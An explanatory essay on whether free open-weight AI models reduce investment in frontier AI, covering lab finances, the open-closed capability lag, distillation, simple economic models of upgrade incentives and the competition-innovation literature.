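# Whether cheap open-weight models slow investment in frontier AI

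## How frontier models are paid for and what open weights change

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, spend billions of dollars a year to build the most capable AI models, and they hope to earn the money back by selling access. Other developers, most of them Chinese, publish models that are nearly as capable and free for anyone to download. Some people conclude that free models will make giant training runs a bad investment, so investors will fund fewer of them and AI will advance more slowly. Others expect no such effect, or think free models will increase spending.

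### What a frontier lab spends money on

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. It pays for research into what to train and how, then for the training run (the computation that sets the weights), and then for inference (running the finished model to answer customers' requests).

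Most of the development bill goes on research rather than the giant training runs whose cost people usually discuss. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study by Denain and Wu (2026) for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about a tenth of that going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, computer-generated training data, basic research and models that were never released. The two smaller Chinese companies in the study, MiniMax and Z.ai, put 23% and 12% of their research computing into final runs.

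Research and training are fixed costs. A lab pays them before it sells anything, and the amount doesn't depend on how many customers the model attracts. The cost of inference, or running the model, grows with use. Ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains, whereas one more copy of an ordinary computer program costs its maker almost nothing. Labs therefore mostly charge business customers by the token, a short word or part of one. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, an essay in the technology strategy newsletter Stratechery, gives the example of a lab that spends 50 cents to generate the tokens that bring in a dollar. Its serving costs would be $50 million on $100 million of revenue, or $50,000 on $100,000.

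The two kinds of cost overlap a little in practice. Labs often have to buy computing capacity before they know how many customers they will have (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026), and a lab that buys too much pays for idle chips.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before research and training. A lab can have a good one and still lose a lot of money. Here is an invented lab in three different years, in billions of dollars:

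| | Year 1 | Year 2: usage doubles | Year 2, if prices also fall 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Inference | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Gross profit | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| Research and training | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Staff and other costs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Operating result | −4 | +1 | −7 |

In the first year, the lab keeps half of its revenue as gross profit and loses $4 billion. Growth eliminates the loss because gross profit doubles while research and training cost the same. In the last column, the lab serves as many requests as in the middle one, but the price cut reduces gross profit dollar for dollar and leaves a bigger loss than in the first year. The first column is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic had a gross margin of 40% in 2025 and lost $5.2 billion on $4.5 billion of revenue.

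If the lab stopped training, its first-year loss of $4 billion would become a profit of $3 billion, but the profit would last only until somebody else offered a model as good. Because frontier models hold a small lead, Epoch AI concludes that a company that stayed at one level of capability would struggle to keep its advantage, so it has to keep building better models or offer better services around them.

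### Where the money comes from

Frontier labs draw on four sources of money. The first is customer revenue, which has so far covered only part of the stand-alone labs' costs. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and revenue of about $13 billion, according to reported accounts reviewed in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing and owns part of it.

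Equity fills much of the gap. Investors buy shares, which the lab does not have to repay, and get a claim on its future earnings. According to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, the company raised $65 billion this way in a single round in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors who pay that price are counting on profits that are years away. If they came to believe that free models would wipe out those profits, equity would probably be the first source of funding to dry up.

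Debt matters most for capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front. Few young companies could borrow that much on their own credit, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic got around this. A company set up for the purpose arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo. It uses the money to buy Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are used, covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of this protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the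 other $4.5 billion, which is unprotected and repaid last. Similar arrangements backed by Google raised another $15.2 billion for data centers.

Unlike a shareholder, a lender earns only interest, so it cares whether the payments arrive and has little reason to care how large the lab's profits become. This money would become scarce only if thin margins threatened the lease payments themselves or worried Broadcom and Google.

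The fourth source is the cash flow of a parent company. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and can put it into AI whether or not their models pay for themselves. Like Amazon and Microsoft, Google is also a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies), so it can rent out capacity its own lab doesn't need. Even these companies have limited cash. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. Google had by then announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

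OpenAI and Anthropic depend on revenue, shareholders and lenders, while the labs inside Google and Meta depend mainly on their parent companies. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, falls in between because it sold shares to the public in June 2026 and rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI notes. The developers of open models differ in the same way. Alibaba can support its Qwen models out of a large business, but MiniMax and Z.ai depend on investors' money even more than the American labs do. Epoch AI found in Z.ai's listing documents that the company took in $27 million and spent $312 million in the first half of 2025.

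### What happens when a company releases the weights

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run. With a closed model, customers send requests through the developer's product or paid interface and never receive the weights. Open-weight is a looser term than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by an organization that campaigns for open models, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Some licences also restrict how the weights may be used.

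Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. Fireworks, an American firm that runs models for others, offers Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Hosts like Fireworks didn't pay for the research or the training run, so they don't have to recover those costs. Suppose it costs $2 to generate a million tokens and the first host charges $5. A second host can download the same weights and charge $4, and a third can charge $3. This competition pushes the price of an open model toward the cost of inference, including chips and electricity, plus an ordinary profit. When computing capacity is short, however, hosts have more customers than they can serve and no reason to undercut each other.

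A closed lab has to charge more than inference costs to recover its spending on research and training. How much more it can charge depends on whether customers see an open model as a substitute. Commoditization makes rival products interchangeable, so that buyers choose on price, but AI models are only partly commoditized. Stratechery argues that correct answers are interchangeable but tokens from different models are not. A buyer who wants the cheapest answer therefore has to compare the cost of finished work rather than the price per token. Kimi K3, for example, cost half as much per output token as Sol, a closed OpenAI model, but it reportedly used so many more tokens that the price advantage disappeared.

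Running a model also costs money, even when its weights are free. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, many times what a good laptop has. Smaller open models run on modest hardware but are less capable. By Mozilla's count, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the overall leader on a widely used index of capability, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scores 23 points below. Of 1,411 developers in Mozilla's survey, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, more than named anything else. Most people who use a large open model will therefore pay a host to run it, and the host's price is the one closed labs have to worry about.

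### Distillation and the open-closed lag

Developers of open models still have to pay for training, but they can spend less than the leaders because the leaders go first. According to Denain and Wu, followers pick up ideas from papers and rumors, study how rivals' models behave, and sometimes need only know that something is possible. If a lab like OpenAI uses nine-tenths of its research computing to find out what works, a follower that already knew all the answers could in principle skip that part, though no real follower knows them all. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should spend a larger share of their research budget on final training runs. They found this at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

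The most direct shortcut is distillation, in which a developer sends a great many requests to another, usually stronger, model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. The frontier labs' terms of service forbid distillation, but the requests look much like any others, and Stratechery considers the practice nearly impossible to stop. Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, whom Stratechery quotes, argue that distillation only shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong model and a near-frontier one, and that Chinese labs owe the strong model they start from to their own researchers and computing power. The problem for investors in a frontier lab is that each advance they pay for also gives competitors a better model to distill.

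The open-closed lag is the time before an open-weight model matches a closed model's capability. Epoch AI measures it with an index that combines many tests into one score. In its latest overall estimate, from May 2026, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 when it came out in April 2026, a score Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed the previous November. Scores for single models are uncertain by several points, so the average is more reliable than a comparison of any two models.

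Other estimates of the lag run from about three months to ten. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025. Mozilla, which measured the length of tasks models can complete, puts it at 4.4 months. It also put the gap on Epoch's index at five points in September 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months, and the UK government's AI institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The widest range comes from *How far behind are open models?*, which compared 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests probably overstate the open models' ability somewhat. Four months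 is a fair estimate for general capability, but the lag is likely longer for difficult specialized work.

The lag matters to investors because it limits how long a lab can charge a premium. Suppose a lab spends $4 billion to develop a model that earns $800 million a month after inference costs until an equally good open model drives the price down to the cost of inference. The lab breaks even after five months. If the open model arrives after four months, the lab has recovered only $3.2 billion. If it arrives after eight, the lab is $2.4 billion ahead. In practice, customers do not all switch at once and labs keep releasing new models, so the example shows little more than that a shorter lag reduces what a training run can earn.

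### The links of the slowdown argument

According to the slowdown argument, open-weight models reduce the returns on frontier models and therefore reduce investment in building them. The argument has four steps and fails if any of them is wrong.

1. Open models lower prices. Customers have to treat them as substitutes for the frontier models, at least for enough of their work that closed labs must charge less.
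2. Lower prices cut expected returns. This holds only if usage does not grow fast enough, and inference costs do not fall fast enough, to make up for the lower price.
3. Lower returns cut investment. Shareholders, lenders and parent companies would all have to respond to weaker profits from selling models, and each group has its own reasons for paying.
4. Less investment slows capability. Progress would have to depend on the amount of money spent, so that labs could not make up the loss with better methods.

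## The argument that open models reduce frontier investment

On July 17, 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in an X post about Kimi K3 that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". He was surprised that self-described accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were so excited about them. He concluded that "in the end, open-weight models deter further AI capex" (full text reposted by onusoz, 2026).

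Ball gave no reason in the post, but he clarified his meaning when critics replied. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that he distinguished how fast people adopt AI from how fast the best models improve. In his view, open models do about as much for adoption as closed ones, but they slow improvement in the best models because a company has little reason to spend billions on a training run if a free model will soon match the result. Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, objected that putting AI to use is progress too. That may be so, but Ball's claim was about AI development, which can slow in a country even as its use of AI grows.

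Ball had described the labs' finances a month earlier, in an essay that the programmer Willison (2026) excerpts. He wrote that frontier models cost an enormous amount to train, and that labs earn back a significant part of that in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He was objecting to government delays to new releases, which take time from the start of that period. A good open model also shortens the period, because competition arrives sooner.

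Ball works for OpenAI, so he has an obvious interest in the matter. OpenAI sells access to closed models and faces price pressure from Moonshot and DeepSeek, as The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* points out. Tim Sweeney, who runs the games company Epic, compared Ball to a taco corporation warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand. But Ball held similar views before OpenAI hired him, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*. In 2024 Ball praised the victories America had won through open technology, and he stands by that. Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* notes that he was also the main staff author of the White House's AI Action Plan, and he says he worked there on ideas that strongly supported open-weight AI. He was not repeating company policy either, since OpenAI later signed an industry letter in favor of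 open weights, described in Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*. Ball regrets the effect he predicts, partly because he thinks it could end with the state providing AI.

### Lambert's two channels

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has spent years building open models, thinks Ball is right and is glad of it. Strong open models "massively reduce the margin potential for the closed labs", he writes in *Kimi K3*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He expects this to slow investment because the labs will have less profit to reinvest in future models, and because the market will value the labs less, which will hurt their later funding rounds.

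In the first channel, a company that funds itself has one dollar less to spend on research for each dollar of margin it loses. OpenAI had no profit to reinvest in 2025 because its costs were far above its revenue. Thinner margins increase such a lab's losses, so it has to raise more money from outsiders. Much of the first channel's effect on stand-alone labs therefore depends on the second channel.

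The second channel works through terminal value, which is what investors expect a company to be worth at the end of the period they can forecast. It accounts for most of the price of a young, loss-making company. Suppose a lab needs $20 billion. If investors value it at $200 billion including the new money, the lab sells them 10% of itself. If they value it at only $50 billion because they expect free models to reduce its profits, the lab has to sell 40% to raise the same amount. The existing owners would probably choose to raise less money and do less training.

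OpenAI and Anthropic also received more than 60% of the venture capital committed to US startups in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the data firm PitchBook in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Venture funds have promised their backers cash from a few enormous stock market listings, and Axios reports that the tech industry's new enthusiasm for open models makes that promise less credible. Much of the venture money now depends on the same expectation, so if investors came to doubt it, both labs would be affected at once.

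Lambert doesn't think the effect is huge. He expects it to delay the most transformative AI, but not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from ranking among the world's most valuable companies. He calls the result a net good for society because cheap models let more businesses build AI suited to their own work, a handful of labs make fewer of the decisions, and everybody gets more time to deal with the problems new capabilities bring.

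His interests are opposed to Ball's. He directs Trillium Labs, a non-profit that works on the open science of frontier AI, and he is a paid adviser to Arcee AI and Mercor, according to the disclosures in Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*. Arcee builds open-weight models, according to his post in Interconnects, *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026). He says he invests only in index funds. Because the two have opposed interests, their agreement on the direction of the effect is some evidence for it, though not strong evidence, since both have reason to believe that open models matter a lot and neither estimates how much investment they deter.

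### Taylor's model of the decision to upgrade

Two years before Kimi K3, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata (2024), worked out a simple version of the economics in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* She guessed that open models do not intensify the race between AI developers, contrary to claims she had seen.

Suppose that one company trains closed models for profit and has n identical customers. Write f(x) for the value, in dollars per customer per day, of a model that cost x to train. The best open model cost x and is free to use. The company's closed model cost more, y, and is better. A customer who can have f(x) for nothing will pay at most the difference, f(y) − f(x), for the closed model. Over m days the company therefore takes in

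n × m × [f(y) − f(x)].

A better open model raises f(x) and lowers this revenue. So far the model agrees with Ball.

Now suppose the company already has the model that cost y and is deciding whether to train a better one at cost z. The upgrade would bring in n × m × [f(z) − f(x)]. Subtract what the company would have earned anyway, and the gain from upgrading is

n × m × [f(z) − f(y)].

The open model does not change what the company gains by replacing its old model with a new one, because it reduces the revenue from both by the same amount. The incentive to upgrade is the same whether the free model is mediocre or fairly good, as long as it is worse than the model the company already sells.

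The result changes if the open model overtakes the company's present one. Let a new open model, with training cost x′, arrive after k days, and let it be better than y but worse than z. A company that didn't upgrade earns nothing from then on, because its customers can get something better for free. A company that did upgrade can still charge f(z) − f(x′). The gain from upgrading becomes

n × k × [f(z) − f(y)] + n × (m − k) × [f(z) − f(x′)].

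Since f(x′) is larger than f(y), the second part is smaller than it would have been without the new open model. For each remaining day, the company loses f(x′) − f(y) per customer, the amount by which the open model has passed its old one.

This example assumes one million customers and a period of 300 days. The open model is worth $1 a day to each customer, the company's current model $3, and the upgrade $5. Training the upgrade costs $500 million. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

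| Open model's daily value | Revenue without upgrade | Revenue with upgrade | Gain from upgrading | Gain minus cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $1 | 600 | 1,200 | 600 | +100 |
| Stays at $2 | 300 | 900 | 600 | +100 |
| Rises from $1 to $4 after day 100 | 200 | 600 | 400 | −100 |

In the first two rows, the upgrade gains the company $600 million and the run is profitable, although the better open model in the second row reduces the company's revenue by $300 million whether or not it upgrades. In the last row, the upgraded model earns $4 a day from each customer for 100 days and $1 a day for the other 200. The upgrade then gains $400 million, which is not enough to make the run profitable.

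Each day the $4 open model is delayed adds $1 million to the gain from the training run. The run breaks even if the open model arrives on day 200 and is profitable if the model arrives later. A smaller upgrade, to a model worth $4, would normally gain $300 million, but it gains only $100 million if an equally good open model arrives after day 100. An open model arriving then reduces the gain from either upgrade by $200 million, which is two-thirds of the small upgrade's gain and a third of the large one's. A lab in this position might give up, but if it continues, it has good reason to prefer a large upgrade to a small one.

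### The decision to stay in business

A training run can earn back its cost while the company as a whole loses money. A company deciding whether to train a new model compares the extra revenue from the model with the extra cost of training it. Deciding whether to start a company or stay in business means comparing all revenue with all costs, and an open model makes that comparison less favorable even if it never catches up with frontier models.

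If the company in the example also spends $500 million on research and staff, its total spending with the upgrade is $1 billion. With the open model at $1, it takes in $1.2 billion and makes a profit of $200 million. With the open model at $2, it takes in $900 million and loses $100 million. A company that stays in business would still do better to upgrade, since without the upgrade it would take in $300 million, spend $500 million and lose $200 million. But an investor who expected this loss would not fund the company.

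Lambert's second channel works through this larger decision. Investors who buy shares in a lab pay for a claim on all its future profits, and an open model can reduce those profits without making any particular upgrade a bad investment. The damage would therefore appear first in funding rounds, while a lab that had already raised its money could keep training at full speed for some time.

### What the model leaves out

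Taylor assumes a single closed lab, and acknowledges that this is unrealistic. If two labs sold equally good models, each would undercut the other until neither earned much. Her defense is that models differ, so one lab may have something like a monopoly on programming and another on a different task. Open models matter less where closed models compete for the same customers. If a customer's second choice is a cheap closed model, improvements to a worse open model won't change what the customer pays, because closed rivals have already taken the profit that the open model would have taken. Rivalry may also drive each lab to spend more to stay ahead, which her analysis can't represent because it includes only one lab.

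An extreme case with several labs does support the slowdown argument. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they get there in 18 months. If every lab published its findings immediately, they would take 69 months, as they would if they chose their pace together, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the catastrophic risk that its research adds.

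Gan's figures are illustrative. He takes the 18 months from a published scenario and sets the strength of competition so that racing labs put half their computing into research. In his model, labs divide up a stock of computing that grows whatever they do, so the result is about how fast they choose to go rather than how much money they can raise. He also notes that real releases arrive late and that labs keep some research private. thezvi reaches a similar view without a model. He thinks that if frontier labs had to publish their models, losing the financial reward would probably outweigh everything else, but that past open releases also sped up development by letting others build on them. The leading labs currently keep their best models closed, and the labs that publish theirs are mostly followers.

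Assuming that customers are identical simplifies the analysis, because the company can then charge everyone the most they would pay. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) instead lets customers differ in how much they care about quality. A customer with sensitivity s gets a benefit of s × q − p from a model of quality q at price p. When a leader faces a cheaper, weaker rival, the customers who care most about quality stay with the leader, those in the middle take the rival's model, and those who care least buy nothing if both models cost money.

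With a free rival and sensitivities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the leader earns the most by charging half the difference in quality, and half the customers pay. If the average customer values each model as in the table, the leader's revenue and the gain from each upgrade are half what they were. The gain is now $300 million in each of the first two rows and $200 million in the third. Taylor's pattern still holds, but a $500 million run would lose money in every row. Differences between customers therefore make it harder to recover a fixed cost, unless the company can charge each group a different price.

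The lab also benefits because some customers will not use a particular open model, however good it is. thezvi thinks an established company working with the government or on critical infrastructure would already be wary of Chinese models. The lab does not have to compete with the open model for customers who refuse to use it, so it can keep charging them for the full value of its own.

The assumption that serving customers costs nothing is the least realistic of the three. Taylor reasons that the cost of running a model tends to be small next to revenue, but Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than half of its 2025 revenue on it. However, open models also cost money to run. If a host charges 50 cents a day for the open model, a customer will pay 50 cents more for the closed one than if the open model were free. If the closed model also costs 50 cents a day to run, the lab keeps the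 same $2 as before. Serving costs reduce the lab's profit only if its own model costs more to run than the host charges for the open one, and increase it if the lab's model costs less.

Kimi K3's price gave closed labs some protection of this kind. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A customer who switched from Sol would have saved only about a tenth.

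Taylor's model is also about training runs, while Ball's claim is about capex, which pays for data centers that both train and run models. Someone has to own the chips that run Kimi K3. If customers moved from closed models to open ones and used just as much AI, the labs might cancel training runs while cloud companies kept buying chips. Ball's claim also requires that the lost training runs, or the lower prices, reduce total spending on data centers.

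### Copying and the case for intellectual property

Stout (2026) accuses Ball of inconsistency in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a reply on the policy blog Truth on the Market. Stout argues that free substitutes pose little threat if customers keep paying for frontier capabilities, and that if customers switch, those capabilities were not worth their price and the switch is ordinary competition.

The last row of the table is a counterexample to the first half of this. Customers pay for the upgraded model on all 300 days, but the run still loses money because they pay too little after day 100. The second half holds up better. In that row, the upgrade is worth $400 million more to customers than what they would otherwise have used, and the company collects all of it. If the open model was coming anyway, society can do without a run that costs $500 million to produce $400 million of value.

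Distillation changes this conclusion. Suppose the $4 open model appears on day 100 only because its developer trained it on the outputs of the $5 upgrade. If the company doesn't upgrade, the open model stays at $1 and the company earns $600 million from its current model. If it does upgrade, it earns $400 million in the first 100 days and $200 million in the rest, for the same total. The company gains nothing from an upgrade worth $600 million to its customers, so it won't pay even $1 million for the training run. This case is stylized, and distillation explains only part of the quality of real open models. Ball himself wrote that it can't explain away Kimi K3. But the slowdown argument is strongest when followers depend on the leader's latest model, because the leader's spending on a new model then also helps its competitors improve sooner, which reduces its return.

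Intellectual property law exists to deal with this problem. A new drug may cost a great deal to develop and very little to copy. If anyone could copy it immediately, competition would push its price down to the cost of making the pills, and the developer would never recover the cost of the research. A patent bars copies for a limited time so that the developer can charge more. Taylor finds her result unsurprising because lawmakers protect inventions to encourage people to produce them, and free alternatives make protected work less valuable. For the lab, the arrival of a good open model is rather like a patent expiring and generic drugs appearing.

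A drug company, however, knows years ahead when its patent will expire, while a lab has to guess when a competitor will catch up. A patent also stops competitors who make the same invention independently. A lab's secrecy and terms of service don't stop a competitor from reaching the same level through its own research. That makes investment in a frontier model riskier than the comparison with drugs suggests.

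Patents also have drawbacks. While a drug patent lasts, some people who would have bought the drug at the generic price go without it, and other inventors may have to pay to build on the idea. Lambert bases his case for open models on the same drawbacks. He would accept slower progress at the frontier in return for wider use and more time to adapt. That is a judgment about what AI progress is worth, not a disagreement with Ball about economics.

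## The argument that competition from open models speeds up spending

Ball and Lambert expect a lab to spend less on its next model if a free competitor is close behind. Others expect it to spend more, because it must release a better model before its customers leave. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) made this case shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He accepts that closed models may lead the industry's progress while open ones copy them and lower prices. But he doesn't expect that to slow innovation, because competition "tends to do the opposite".

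Tunguz invests in start-ups, and those that build products on AI models gain when models get cheaper and better. His evidence is also thin, because neither of his examples shows an open model making a lab spend more on training. He notes that OpenAI had halved its inference costs, which saves the lab money, and that the industry was redoubling its efforts to catch up with Fable, Anthropic's leading model, which is closed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) attributes higher research spending at frontier labs to fierce competition in general, not to open models in particular.

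Some replies to Taylor's 2024 post are more specific about open models. In one, a hypothetical lab wants profits but would rather not advance AI as fast as it can. Without an open competitor, it can keep earning money from its current model. With one close behind, it has to go as fast as possible, and it goes bankrupt if the open model catches up. Another reply argues that people who succeed in starting a company tend to believe strongly in their own success. They would take a long time to accept that models no longer make money, and meanwhile they would push to stay ahead. But they couldn't fund training runs unless investors shared their optimism.

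### Arrow and Schumpeter

Kenneth Arrow (1962), in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention", explained why a firm without competitors may have little reason to innovate. If it earns $10 million a year from its current product and would earn $14 million from a better one, switching adds only $4 million a year. An outsider with no product to replace would gain the whole $14 million. Economists call this the replacement effect.

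Arrow proved that an invention that lowers production costs is worth more to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry than to a monopolist. If the invention is major, the inventor can collect as much in license fees as a monopolist would earn with it. The monopolist gains only that amount minus the profit it already had. If the invention is minor, the inventor can charge producers up to the amount they save on each unit. The monopolist gains less because it restricts output to keep its price high, so it sells fewer units.

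Arrow's argument assumes that inventors can charge others for using their inventions. He granted that a monopolist might be better able to keep the value of an invention, and frontier labs have trouble doing so because of distillation. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that his ranking of competition above monopoly can also reverse for new products. A firm that sells both the old product and the new one can avoid undercutting itself, whereas a separate seller of the old product will cut its price to keep customers. In the market the paper analyzes, a monopolist has more reason to innovate than a newcomer facing such a seller if the new product is better than the old one. A frontier lab is in the newcomer's position when an open model offers last year's capabilities at little more than the cost of inference.

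Joseph Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) emphasized how firms pay for innovation. He compared long-term investment in a changing industry to shooting at a target that moves jerkily. Firms therefore look for protection, such as patents, secrecy or long contracts, and many of the largest plans would never start if competitors could move in at once. A few firms earn far more than was needed to get them to invest, and their profits "lure capital on to untried trails". By his account, about half of American corporations in the mid-1920s lost money, broke even, or earned too little to have justified the effort.

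If investors in AI behave the same way, an open model that limits the largest possible profits could reduce funding even for labs that would never have earned them. Arrow's and Schumpeter's arguments can both be right about the same lab, because Arrow's is mainly about what a firm gains from its next product and Schumpeter's is about whether anyone will fund the attempt.

### When a better model becomes worth more

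Competition can increase the gain from innovating even while it reduces profits. In this example, a lab has an old model and could train a new one. The amounts are the lab's profits in billions of dollars, before subtracting the cost of the training run.

| | Profit with old model | Profit with new model | Gain from innovating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little competition | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Open model mainly hurts the old one | 2 | 12 | 10 |
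| Open model mainly hurts the new one | 8 | 9 | 1 |

If the run costs $6 billion, the lab in the first row keeps its old model and its $10 billion profit. In the second row, the lab pays for the run because it ends up with $6 billion, compared with $2 billion if it keeps the old model. It earns less than it did before the open model appeared, but it spends $6 billion more on training. In the third row, it keeps the old model again.

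The second row supports the view that competition speeds up spending, but only if the lab can stay in business. If the remaining $6 billion doesn't cover the lab's other fixed costs, investors may not fund the lab, even though training is its better choice.

### The inverted U

In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) built a model in which more competition can speed up or slow down innovation. Two firms compete in each industry, and neither can get more than one step ahead because the other automatically copies the leader's previous technology.

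When one of two firms is ahead, it earns a profit of π. When they are level, each earns επ, where ε is a half if they collude fully and zero if they compete on price without restraint. A level firm that pulls ahead therefore gains (1 − ε)π. If π is $10 billion, the gain is $5 billion under full collusion and $10 billion under unrestrained competition. More competition therefore makes level firms do more research, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect.

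A firm that has fallen behind earns nothing until it catches up. Competition reduces what the firm will earn after catching up, so it does less research. Economists call this the Schumpeterian effect.

The balance depends on how much of the time the firms are level. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to break away, so they stay level for long periods and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is intense, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to follow. The industry is then uneven most of the time, and further competition slows innovation. A graph of innovation against competition is therefore shaped like an upside-down U.

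Aghion and colleagues found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, using data on 311 firms listed in London, covering 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by how low profits were relative to sales. Innovation peaked where profits, after the cost of capital, were about 5% of sales. The curve was steeper in industries whose firms were technologically close. They found the same pattern when they used privatizations, European market integration and competition rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused.

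Research spending, the measure of innovation closer to the question about AI labs, followed the same shape, but the result was not statistically significant because far fewer firms had reported their spending. *An empirical model of fleet modernization* (2024), a study of Brazilian airlines, cites Dutch research with a similar result and notes that most such work compares industries. An average across industries such as brewing, steel and telecoms can't show which side of the curve AI is on.

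In the model, progress and spending can also move in opposite directions. Easier copying shortens a leader's advantage, so level firms do less research, but it also makes firms level more often. If a leader's profit is half of the industry's sales and level firms each earn 30% as much as a leader, the model's formulas give a mixed result. Raising the rate of free copying from zero to 0.2 steps a year makes new advances about 7% more frequent but cuts research spending by about 27%. In that case, Tunguz would be right about the pace of progress, and Ball would be right about spending.

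### Two closed labs and an open model

In Taylor's model, which has a single closed lab, an open model never increases the gain from upgrading. An open model can increase that gain if there is a second closed lab.

In a simple example, two labs each sell a model worth $3 a day to each of a million customers. They split the customers equally and both charge the full $3 rather than undercut each other. If one lab upgraded to a model worth $5, the other would cut its price as far as it could, so the upgraded lab could charge every customer the $2 difference. The table shows one lab's daily revenue in millions of dollars, ignoring the cost of inference.

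| Open model's daily value | Revenue when level | Revenue when ahead | Gain from getting ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open model | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| $1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Until the open model is worth more than $3, the value of what both closed labs now sell, it reduces the labs' earnings only when they are level. It doesn't reduce the leader's earnings, because competition from the other closed lab already holds down the leader's price. The gain from getting ahead therefore rises as the open model improves, until that model matches what both labs now sell. After that, the gain falls as the open model approaches the upgrade.

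Competition from an open model does not increase spending in this way if the closed labs were already undercutting each other, because labs with equally good models were then making no profit for the open model to take away. Anthropic's estimated gross margin of 40% in 2025 suggests that prices had not fallen that far. The gain from training a better model also lasts only until the open model improves, so the training run may still not pay for itself if open models soon catch up with closed ones.

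### Cheaper entry

Open models could also increase spending by bringing more developers into the competition. A newcomer can build on published weights, copy published methods and hire people who learned their skills on open models. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that research activity increased after Meta released LLaMA, an advanced open model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that long-term bond markets moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. One of several explanations it offers is that open models let a wider range of firms invest in developing and using AI.

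Much of this investment is likely to stay below the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the computing needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied. At the frontier, progress came mainly from using nearly 5,000 times as much computing, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient, so a newcomer who knows all the published methods still has to pay for the chips. In Habibi's theory, too, only larger firms find it profitable to train a new model once good open ones are available.

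If entrants did reach the frontier, the race could become much faster. In Gan's model, each added lab gives the others one more competitor to win a commercial prize from. With two labs, each puts 11% of its computing into research. That share rises to 50% with three labs and 95% with four, the most the model allows. The period he studies shrinks from about 28 months with two labs to 18 with three and 15 with four.

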